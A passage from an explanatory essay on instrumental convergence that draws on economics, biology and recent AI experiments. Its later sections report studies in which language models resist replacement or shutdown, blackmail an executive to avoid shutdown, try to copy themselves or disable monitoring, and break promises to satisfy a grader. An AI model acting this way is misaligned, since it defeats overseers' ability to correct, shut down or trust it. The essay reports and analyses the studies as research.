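| Ignorant | by its present utility function, without foreseeing that it will play differently | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | by its present utility function, foreseeing that it will play differently | 6 | 0.5 |

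The hedonistic agent types the command, the ignorant agent is indifferent, and the realistic agent refuses. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself, even if it can make any change at any time. Goal preservation therefore depends on how an agent evaluates the future, and high intelligence alone does not guarantee it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that some common learning methods do not meet the conditions. For example, "model-free" agents learn which actions bring reward without predicting their consequences, so they never use their current goal to compare possible futures.

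### When an agent would change its goal

Bostrom lists four kinds of situation in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals:

- Others can see its goals and will treat it better if it changes them. For example, an agent that adopts keeping its promises as a final goal may get deals that others would not offer it otherwise.
- Others have preferences about its goals, which it wants to satisfy or frustrate.
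- It has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent that is motivated by compassion.
- Part of its utility function takes more resources to store or process than it is worth.

In the last case, suppose a clause in the utility function has a one-in-a-million chance of mattering and would then be worth 1,000 units. Its expected value is 0.001 units, so an agent that loses 0.01 units by storing the clause should delete it. Bostrom adds in a footnote that an agent may also have to restate its goal when its picture of the world changes.

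Omohundro describes cases in which an agent under pressure might agree to change its goals. A very poor system might accept payment for adding a marketer's products to its goals. A defeated military system might accept a new utility function that preserves some of its old goals if the alternative is destruction.

These exceptions follow from the same reasoning as the rule, because the agent still judges the change by its present goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) treats many such cases as counterexamples to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, since whether an agent changes its goal often depends on how intelligent it is. The cases are a problem for the claim that goals and intelligence stay independent as an agent develops, but less so for Bostrom's claim about which combinations of the two are possible, which already allows that some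 self-modifying minds would be unstable.

### Binding a future self

Economists usually treat a person's utility function as fixed. Robert Strotz asked in 1955 what people should do if they expect their preferences to change. His paper, *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, opens with a passage from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus has himself tied to the mast so he cannot follow the Sirens' song.

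Suppose a saver gives half weight to any pleasure that is not immediate. On Friday they can spend money for 10 units of pleasure that day, or save it for 15 units a month later. On Monday both pleasures are in the future and worth 5 and 7.5, so the saver plans to save. By Friday, spending is worth 10 and saving still only 7.5, so the saver spends. On Monday, they would give up as much as 2.5 units to lock the money away. Strotz thought this helped to explain Christmas savings clubs, which people joined despite poor returns.

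The saver on Monday reasons as the chess robot does, judging a future self by present preferences. Economists later distinguished "naive" people, who expect to stick to their plans, from "sophisticated" people, who foresee that they won't. These two types correspond closely to Everitt and colleagues' ignorant and realistic agents. The saver also prefers a smaller menu, which violates Kreps's first condition. So an agent that expects its goal to change can have reason to give up options, even though agents generally tend to keep them open.

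The main difference is that a machine able to edit its utility function could remove the desire to follow the song, whereas Odysseus cannot, so he restricts what he can do.

Other economists explained changing tastes without assuming that the utility function changes. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that someone who comes to love classical music has become better at listening to it, while their underlying preferences have stayed the same. In Bostrom's terms, only their instrumental goals have changed.

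Economics also has a precedent for Bostrom's first exception. In the 1980s John Vickers, and later Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, showed that an owner who wants only profit may do better by hiring a manager who wants something else. Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of £15 minus £1 for every unit they sell between them, and each unit costs £3 to make. If both maximise profit, each sells 4 units and earns £16. If one owner visibly hires a manager who maximises sales revenue, that firm sells 6 units, its rival cuts back to 3, and the owner earns £18. The owner gives the firm a different goal because this serves the original one. But if both owners hire such managers, each earns only £10.

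### Faithful genes and changing wants

Biology has a looser parallel in the way cells copy genes. The copying is very accurate, and enzymes correct most of the errors. A human child has only about 70 new single-letter mutations among some six billion letters of DNA. But the enzymes correct errors whatever their effects would be, helpful or harmful. Genes are also not goals. They affect what an animal wants, but the animal does not want to preserve them.

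An animal's wants change throughout its life. Infants want milk, adolescents become interested in sex, and salmon stop eating on their way to spawn. Natural selection favoured these changes because different behaviours at different ages helped the animals' ancestors to reproduce. A child who finds romance disgusting does not usually try to prevent puberty, though an agent guarding its present goals would. Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their values drift, and suggests that this may be because they do not know exactly what their values are.

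### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Whether the ends themselves are reasonable is a separate question. Bostrom's thesis is meant to cover agents with almost any goal, so Southan, Ward and Semler hold that its defenders can appeal only to instrumental rationality.

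Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent that drops its goal makes no instrumental mistake. In an example based on one of theirs, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job will take two days, and she knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day but does not press it, and on the second day she leaves the wall unfinished. On their account, she never failed to take the required means to a goal she had at the time, because she worked towards the goal on the first day and no longer had it on the second. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and they do not predict that AI systems will drop their goals.

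Thorstad cites *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, along with work by Gallow and Sharadin, as pushback against instrumental convergence. The best reply to the paper comes from a critic quoted in an online discussion of it. The critic argues that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue then and knows that it won't be unless she presses it.

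Southan, Ward and Semler anticipated this reply. They agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to make sure that it will later lack the means to its goal. But they make an exception when the means it will lack is the goal itself, because the agent would have stopped caring by the time it failed. The critic answers that an agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the necessary means, whether or not it still has the goal when the failure comes.

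The critic seems to be right about an agent that maximises expected utility. If Marian had thrown away her paint on the first day, everyone would call it a mistake, and throwing away the goal has the same effect on the wall. The exception makes more sense for an agent that wants only to avoid failing at goals it currently has. Such an agent expects no failures whether or not it presses the button, so it has no reason to press. An agent that wants blue walls does have a reason, because it expects a blue wall if it presses and none if it doesn't.

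The disagreement is therefore about what having a goal means. In the discussion, Southan defined a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and did not accept that having one includes a reason to keep it. Southan allowed that AI systems might be built to judge the future by their present values, and would then protect those values, but pointed out that this prediction depends on how people build AI. Bostrom and Omohundro wanted a prediction that would hold even for a very alien superintelligence. This is a fair limit on the thesis, and Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent illustrates it. Gallow, who found that random desires produce some bias towards preserving desires, also assumed an agent that judges the future by its present desires.

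### Self-improvement as investment

The drive to self-improve has a more direct precedent. A firm buys a machine for the same reason that Omohundro's agents improve themselves, which is that a single investment brings benefits for years. If the chess robot spends 50 hours rewriting its search program and saves an hour a day as a result, it recovers that time after 50 days, so the rewrite isn't worthwhile if the robot will be scrapped next week.

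In the 1960s Theodore Schultz, Gary Becker and others applied this reasoning to education and training, which they called investment in human capital. In a model Yoram Ben-Porath published in 1967, people use their existing skills both to earn money and to learn more. They learn most when young, because they have longer to use what they learn. Economists have therefore long studied agents that use their abilities to improve those abilities.

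They have also studied how fast such a process can go. Let A be an agent's ability, and suppose it improves at the rate

dA/dt = k × A^φ

where k is a constant and φ measures how much present ability helps with further improvement. Economists such as Charles Jones use a similar equation for technological progress. If φ is 1, ability doubles at regular intervals. If φ is 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. If φ is 1.5, each takes only about 0.7 times as long, and if the first took a year, ability would become infinite within three and a half years. No real process could do that, but the equation shows how much depends on φ. Omohundro's argument gives agents a reason to improve themselves, but it does not tell us the value of φ.

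Intelligence is not always worth maintaining. Bostrom notes that information has no instrumental value to an agent if it will never affect a decision. He gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain.

Omohundro doubts that designers could stop a system from improving itself when doing so benefits it. In the AGI-08 talk, he imagines a system that feels nauseous whenever it considers changing its source code. That system could still build other agents to do the improved computations, or add a new layer of software and change that instead. A person who wants to think better has fewer options, and cannot copy a learned skill into a thousand other people.

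### Rewriting the process that decides

Self-improvement can put goal preservation at risk. A firm that buys a bad machine can usually recognise the mistake and replace it, but an agent that rewrites its own decision process may lose the ability to recognise a mistake, or stop regarding it as one. Suppose each upgrade makes an agent 10 per cent more effective but has a 1 per cent chance of corrupting its goal, after which it achieves nothing that it now values. Each upgrade multiplies its expected utility by 1.1 × 0.99 = 1.089, so the agent accepts every one. After 100 upgrades, there is a 63 per cent chance that it has lost its original goal, even if it valued that goal above everything else.

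One way to avoid this is to accept only changes that are provably beneficial. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will raise its expected utility. But if the new version will also act on proofs, the old one needs some reason to trust them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out in 2013 that Martin Löb's theorem makes that trust difficult to justify, a problem that does not arise in the theory of investment. A consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so an agent that relies on such a system cannot straightforwardly approve a successor that relies on it too.

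Economics has a precedent for using a decision process to decide on its own replacement. Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson (2004) studied societies that vote on how to vote, and called a voting rule self-stable if a society using it would not vote to replace it with another. In their model, the voters remain after a rule changes and can judge the result by their own interests. A machine that rewrites both its utility function and its way of reasoning may have no such independent judge.

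The stability of a realistic agent can be a problem for its designers. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent given the wrong utility function will resist attempts to correct it. Some designers hope to avoid this by letting the agent learn what people value, so that its utility function changes as it learns. But if the agent evaluates those future changes by its initial utility function, it will have an incentive to rewrite itself so that it stops learning.

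## What people, animals and AI systems are observed to do

Everitt and colleagues proved what certain idealised agents would do. Researchers can also observe lottery winners, lions and language models, which may not resemble those agents. Economics, biology and the instrumental convergence thesis lead to different expectations about what researchers will observe.

| View | Who seeks resources and survival | When they stop | Effect of greater capability |
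|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | anyone who gains more than it costs | when one more unit is worth less than its cost | more acquisition, if costs fall |
| Biology | organisms with wants that helped their ancestors | when an inherited mechanism such as hunger switches off | little, unless selection favours it |
| The AI thesis | agents with a wide range of final goals | late or never, if they are strong optimizers | more acquisition, for more goals |

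Much ordinary behaviour fits all three theories. Someone who retires after forty years of work may have earned enough, have wants that fade with age, or have goals that more work would no longer serve. An observation distinguishes between the theories only if something that matters to one of them, such as a person's wealth or a model's goal or training, changes while everything else stays the same.

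### Lottery winners and their jobs

A lottery is close to an experiment on how a larger budget changes people's behavior. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues compared Swedish players who won prizes of different sizes. People who buy more tickets tend to win more, and they may also differ in how much they like to work, so the researchers compared players only within groups where chance alone decided the size of the prize. One group was made up of 1,509 people who each won exactly one prize of the same type in the December 1990 draw. The study covered about 200,000 people of working age and used official registers to track their earnings in the years that followed.

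A Swedish lottery prize of a million kronor, about $140,000, was worth nearly six years of the median Swede's disposable income. Winning it shortened the average working week by 1.3 hours, or 4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 0.8 to 1.8 hours). Yearly earnings fell almost at once by about 11,000 kronor, or 5.5 per cent, and the effect lasted for more than ten years. The share of winners in work fell by only about 2 percentage points. Larger prizes had roughly proportionate effects, with little sign of a threshold above which people stopped working. An earlier survey of lottery players in Massachusetts found a similar effect, with earnings falling by about 11 per cent of the extra income.

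Economists expect someone who wins a large prize to give up some earnings for more free time, because each further krona is worth a little less to a richer person, while an hour of free time is worth at least as much as before. If most people were like Ines, who wanted money for a single concert, the prize would have given them all the money they wanted and they would have resigned. If they had wanted as much money as possible, whatever they had to give up for it, they would have kept working as before.

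The result is evidence about how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer, but working hours are an imperfect measure of how much people want resources. Some winners may have kept their jobs because they liked them, and the Swedish pension system encourages most people to retire at 65 however much money they have. Winners also still faced the same laws and rivals as everyone else, so we can learn little from the study about agents close to absolute power.

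The lottery study also found that winners reduced their own earnings more than their spouses did. Economists have often treated a household as a single agent with one utility function, but in that case it should not matter which spouse wins, because the money serves the same goals either way. Theories of agents with a unified goal can therefore fail even for a couple, and it is an open question how well they fit a language model.

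### Idle animals

Many animals spend a surprisingly large share of their active time doing nothing. *Time resources and laziness in animals* (Herbers, 1981) explains this without assuming that animals maximise anything. In its model, an animal that only needs to stay alive starts feeding when it is hungry and stops when it no longer is, much as a thermostat turns a boiler on and off.

The model is a Markov chain, which is like a Markov decision process without any choices. Suppose a hungry animal has a 40 per cent chance of filling its stomach in any given hour, and a full one has a 10 per cent chance of becoming hungry again. In the long run, the share of its time that it spends foraging is

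0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 20 per cent

and it is idle for the other 80 per cent. If food becomes so plentiful that the first chance doubles, foraging falls to 11 per cent. The animal responds to abundance by resting more, whereas a chess robot that found computers easier to get would get more of them.

These numbers are invented, but real ones can be similar. National Wildlife Federation's *Life in the Slow Lane* describes animals reputed to be restless and endlessly hungry that spend about a fifth of their time foraging and 68 per cent at rest. *When carnivores are “full and lazy”* (Jeschke, 2007) compared how much energy predators need with how much they kill. Across 16 species of birds and mammals, the predators reached satiation 88 per cent of the time on average. This is partly because most animals can catch and eat a meal faster than they can digest it, so a full gut ends their hunger while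 food is still available.

Idle animals are good evidence against a careless reading of Lotka, in which every organism takes in as much energy as it can. They are much less useful for distinguishing the biological view from those of economics and instrumental convergence. Resting saves energy and keeps an animal out of its enemies' sight, and a stomach holds little and is a burden to carry. A perfect planner in a lion's body might therefore rest just as often as a lion does. Herbers defined laziness as idleness that has no function, and it is hard to show that an animal gains nothing by resting.

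### Models that judge their own replacement

Language models are better subjects for testing instrumental convergence, because researchers can change one sentence of a model's instructions and repeat the same question many times. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) had models advise on whether to replace one AI system with another. Each of 1,000 scenarios gave both systems' scores on three to five standard tests. The newer system averaged up to 5 percentage points higher.

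Each model judged every scenario twice using the same figures, once after being told it was the system already in use and once after being told it was the proposed replacement. Migliarini and colleagues define the self-preservation rate as the share of scenarios in which a model advises keeping the old system when it has that role, but switching to the new one when it is the replacement. In these cases the advice depends on the model's role, so a model that went only by the evidence would score about zero.

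The 23 models date from 2024 and 2025, and 13 of them scored above 40 per cent. Some of the results appear here beside each model's score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test.

| Model | Science test | Self-preservation rate |
|---|---|---|
| grok-4-fast, without reasoning | 85.7% | 77.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 35.4% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 90.3% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.0% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | 85.6% | 20.3% |
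| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.4% | 3.5% |

Models that did better on the science test, a measure of capability, did not show the tendency more often. Across all 23, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.2, too weak to distinguish from zero in a group this small. The rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, two successive models from one company, differ by 41 points. Differences in training seem to matter more than capability, at least within this range.

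Giving a model more time to reason usually lowered its rate. The open model gpt-oss-20b scored 70 per cent with little reasoning and 38 per cent with a lot. Qwen3-8B went from 86 per cent to 42 per cent when its reasoning was on. This is some evidence against the idea that the models worked out that staying in use would serve some goal, since more reasoning should have helped them do so. But a model that reasons may also recognise that it is being tested. When the instructions for Qwen3-30B mentioned an evaluation, the rate fell from 33 to 20 per cent for the version with reasoning and hardly changed for the version without it.

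Some of the reluctance to switch was ordinary caution. When models judged the same figures with no stake in the result, they also often kept the old system if the improvement was small, because switching has costs. When the improvement was larger, these models favoured the replacement, but models playing the role of the old system still tended to resist.

The models were also more willing to be replaced by a related system. Describing the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one lowered the rate for the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B from 33 to 17 per cent. In a test with real products and their published scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its successor Gemini 3 Pro in 89 per cent of trials, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 per cent. Bostrom's theory could explain this, since an agent that cares most about its goal should accept a successor that shares that goal. The models could equally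 have learned human brand loyalty from the large amount of advertising in their training data.

A low rate does not always indicate good judgement. In the test with real products, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced in at least half of the trials against each challenger, including some with worse scores, so it may have been consistent because it accepted almost any replacement.

### Shutdown, blackmail and scarcity

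*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews three series of tests in which other researchers observed what models do when they can act on a threat to switch them off.

Palisade Research, an independent group, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would start a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 when it did. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied. When Palisade later made it clearer in the instructions that shutdown took priority over everything else, most models resisted less, but Grok 4 still interfered about 90 per cent of the time.

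Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda objected that the models may simply have received conflicting instructions, one to finish the problems and one to permit the shutdown. The fall from 79 runs to 7 supports this explanation for o3. It works less well for Grok 4, because its instructions specified which command took priority.

Palisade also found that models resisted shutdown more when they were told that they would never run again. A planner whose only goal was to solve the maths problems would have no reason to resist more, because it would lose the same unfinished problems whether or not it was restarted later. So either these models had some goal beyond the task, or they were responding as characters in stories respond to death.

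In 2025, the AI company Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, each working as an email assistant in a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Several models, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. The researchers had removed milder ways to avoid the shutdown, and had not seen similar behaviour in ordinary use. Instructing the models not to blackmail anyone made blackmail less common but did not stop it. The researchers also reported that some models misbehaved even when assured that their replacement would pursue the same goals. This counts against a simple explanation that the models were planning to achieve their goals, because such a replacement should then be acceptable to them.

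Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, examined OpenAI's o1 in 2024. When o1 had a strongly worded goal and found messages about its replacement, it tried to copy itself in about 2 per cent of tests. It tried to disable monitoring in about 5 per cent. Without the strong wording, attempts to disable oversight fell below 1 per cent. Changing the goal changed the behaviour, as we would expect if the model was looking for means to an end. Chin stresses that Apollo was testing whether o1 could recognise such strategies, not how often it would use them in normal work.

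Survival simulations test how AI models act when resources run short. Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami (2025) placed language-model agents in a grid world where moving used energy and agents that ran out died. The agents could gather energy, share it, reproduce or attack one another, and nobody told them to survive. When energy was plentiful, they often shared it and reproduced. Under extreme scarcity, attack rates in the strongest models exceeded 80 per cent. In a similar game by Alireza Mohamadi and Ali Yavari (2025), models could take resources that they knew people needed. Some models never took them, some took them freely, and many took them more often when their own supplies ran low.

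Economists would expect that pattern, since a resource is worth more to an agent that has little of it. Ecologists would expect the same of animals, and novelists would write castaways that way. In a more informative test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure, and compliance fell from 100 per cent to 33 per cent when the route led through a deadly zone. An agent that gives up the task to stay alive either expects to die before it succeeds or treats survival as more than a means of completing the task.

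In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked AI models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to the answers. Larger models chose more consistently, with fewer circular preferences, as Omohundro expected of advanced systems. They were also more opposed to future changes in their values. Models tended to rate outcomes somewhat higher if these gave them influence without coercion, but this tendency showed no clear trend with size. More capable models were less favorable to coercive power.

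If a preference for power came with consistent goals, it should have increased as the models' goals became more consistent. However, this evidence comes from models' answers to questions, and developers train models to give acceptable answers about power. Migliarini and colleagues compared a model's advice in two roles because they did not trust models' statements about wanting to survive.

### Planning, imitation and selection

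A model that resists a shutdown might do so for any of three reasons, and the resistance can look the same in each case.

The behaviour may come from planning toward a goal, as it does in Russell's coffee machine. The AI thesis depends on this explanation. If it is correct, the behaviour should stop when it no longer serves the goal, for example once the task is finished or when a successor will finish it.

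A language model that tries to preserve itself may be imitating human writing. Developers first train it to predict an enormous amount of text, in which people beg for their lives, employees defend their jobs and fictional computers disobey their operators. In a similar situation, the model may continue the story as those texts do. If so, the wording of the prompt and the role the model is given should affect its behavior more than whether survival helps it complete the task.

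Alternatively, training may have selected for the behaviour. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts at a task and adjust the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. If attempts that got around obstacles scored well, the model may also get around a shutdown, without reasoning about its future. Palisade's researchers suggested this as part of the explanation for their results, since models trained on maths and programming are rewarded mostly for correct final answers. If so, the behaviour should depend on the model's training history.

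Anthropic's later work gives some support to imitation as an explanation. According to Chin, Claude's rate of blackmail in Anthropic's test fell from 65 to 19 per cent after the company trained it on examples of safety principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems. Stories about other machines do not change whether blackmail would work, but they could have changed the model's goals, so the experiment does not rule out planning. Anthropic also found that Claude attempted blackmail far more often when it treated the scenario as real in its reasoning. A planner that expects its developers to punish bad behaviour in tests would do this, and so might a model that has learned what kind of text belongs in a test.

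The explanations can also work together. A model may pick up a strategy from fiction, be rewarded for it in training, and later choose it deliberately. But the explanations lead to different forecasts. If imitation is the main cause, changing the training text should reduce the tendency. If planning is the main cause, the tendency should come back in any capable system with long-term goals, whatever text it was trained on.

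### What reinforcement learning selects

Zador and LeCun argued that machines have no will to survive because they did not evolve. Boudry argued that nothing in a language model depends on some variants leaving more copies than others. Recent work on reinforcement learning weakens these arguments, because researchers have found that the mathematics of natural selection can describe training.

George Price published an equation in 1970 for how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next. When offspring inherit the trait faithfully, the change is

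Cov(fitness, trait)/average fitness

The covariance between a trait and number of offspring is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. In training, reward takes the place of offspring. Suppose 30 per cent of a model's answers flatter the user, and these earn an average reward of 0.7 while the others earn 0.5. The average reward is 0.56 and the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.042. If training made each answer more common in proportion to its reward, the share of flattering answers would rise by 0.042/0.56, or 7.5 percentage points.

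Flattery can become more common during training even if the grader does not reward it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small simulation in which reward depended only on the hidden quality of an action. A trait that did not affect reward became more common if it tended to occur with high quality, and rarer if it tended to occur with low quality. If none of the available actions had the trait, its frequency could not change. Biologists know both effects well. A neutral gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one, and selection cannot change the frequency of a trait that does not vary.

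*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an idea from population genetics to forecast how a model will change. The model's developers multiplied how common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning by its advantage under the reward. The product predicted later changes more accurately than the starting frequency alone. They also fitted a related equation for reward to a single training run, and the equation's predictions for 318 runs had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

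A model can acquire a tendency to avoid interruptions through training, without an evolutionary history of fearing death. Training selects for reward, not survival, so it favors staying in operation only when stopping would reduce the model's reward. Developers who reward models for stopping on request would select for the opposite tendency.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Suppose developers have enough computing power for 1,000 attempts. If all the attempts are at one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task has as many chances to earn reward as a general strategy does. If the attempts are spread evenly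 over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind has 10 chances, while the general strategy still has 1,000.

One general strategy is to work out what the grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for this strategy in versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of one training run, which had no safety training. A model that tries to please its grader and a model that tries to do what its developers intend will act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the models believed by training two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while the other's implied the reverse.

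Both copies then did programming tasks in which they had promised to be honest and could finish only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version broke its promise close to 87 per cent of the time before reading any of the documents, so it already behaved as if finishing would be rewarded. Later versions also sided more with the grader against users or developers on 14 sets of programming tasks. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, the effect changed comparatively little or not at all, which suggests that training had made the models more sensitive to graders in particular.

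In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been shorter or less varied than o3's. If van der Weij and colleagues are right about variety, less varied training could explain the difference, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

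Satisfying the grader helps with nearly every task in training, much as energy helps with nearly every way of life, so this is a form of convergence. It is closer to the biological kind than to Bostrom's, because all training tasks give the same kind of reward. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might seek reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as preventing its developers from modifying it. Only the second would be an instrumental goal, and their measure does not distinguish between the two.

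Seeking reward is also different from seeking power. The late version of o3 mostly kept its promise when it believed honesty would be rewarded, and a similar model might accept shutdown if it believed graders reward compliance. The danger Højmark and colleagues describe arises when no grader is watching or when the model can take control of the reward.

### Amodei's doubts and a reply

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he argues against deriving power-seeking from first principles. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

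Amodei doubts the argument that training will lead AI models to seek power. According to that argument, developers train a model to achieve many different goals in many environments, and gaining power helps with most of these goals, so the model learns a general tendency to gain power and applies it to the real world. Amodei thinks this mistakes a loose argument about incentives for a proof. Much of it depends on the assumption that a model pursues a single, coherent and narrow goal, but Anthropic's researchers have found that models are more complicated. Models take on a wide range of humanlike motives and characters from the text they learn from, and later training mostly selects among these characters. Later training can also teach a model how to do a task, instead of leaving it to find any means that works.

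Amodei expects some of the odd behaviours of AI systems to be persistent and destructive, and he thinks a model could even seek power because it has adopted the personality of a power-hungry character. On this view the risk is real, but nobody can work out its size from a theorem about goals.

A reader who replied online argued that Amodei had overlooked how useful power-seeking is in markets, games, biology and computer security, where models of it make good predictions. The reader thought that if present AI systems do not seek power, it is because they are not yet very powerful. In the reader's view, a system that never came to seek power would be too weak for the most ambitious tasks, and somebody else could build a stronger one that did.

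Another reader answered with the example of a programming agent. It might understand that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing a piece of software, and still just write the software, because its training had shaped it to write code and not to maximise the probability that the code exists. People, too, often find an argument for a drastic plan logically sound but feel no inclination to act on it. The first reader accepted that developers might be able to build such agents, but thought people should look for the lesson in settings with fierce competition and few limits.

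The appeal to competition is the strongest part of the reply, and the least new. Vermeij found that a few powerful organisms can set the conditions for the rest, even though most lineages stay weak. Something similar could happen if a few developers built systems that sought power and the others could not keep up. But that would be a result of selection among systems, not of what almost any goal requires. The claim that present systems are too weak to show the tendency is harder to assess. It may be true, since behaviour can change abruptly with strength, as in the trade-or-fight example, but if so, no test on a weak system could count against the tendency.

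A test of stronger AI systems could still show whether they gather resources because they plan or because training rewarded it. Researchers could train models of increasing ability on varied tasks in which gathering extra resources never improved the result, then give them a task in which it did. Models that only repeat what was rewarded in training should ignore the resources. Models that plan from a goal should start gathering them once they understand the new task, and more capable models should understand it sooner.
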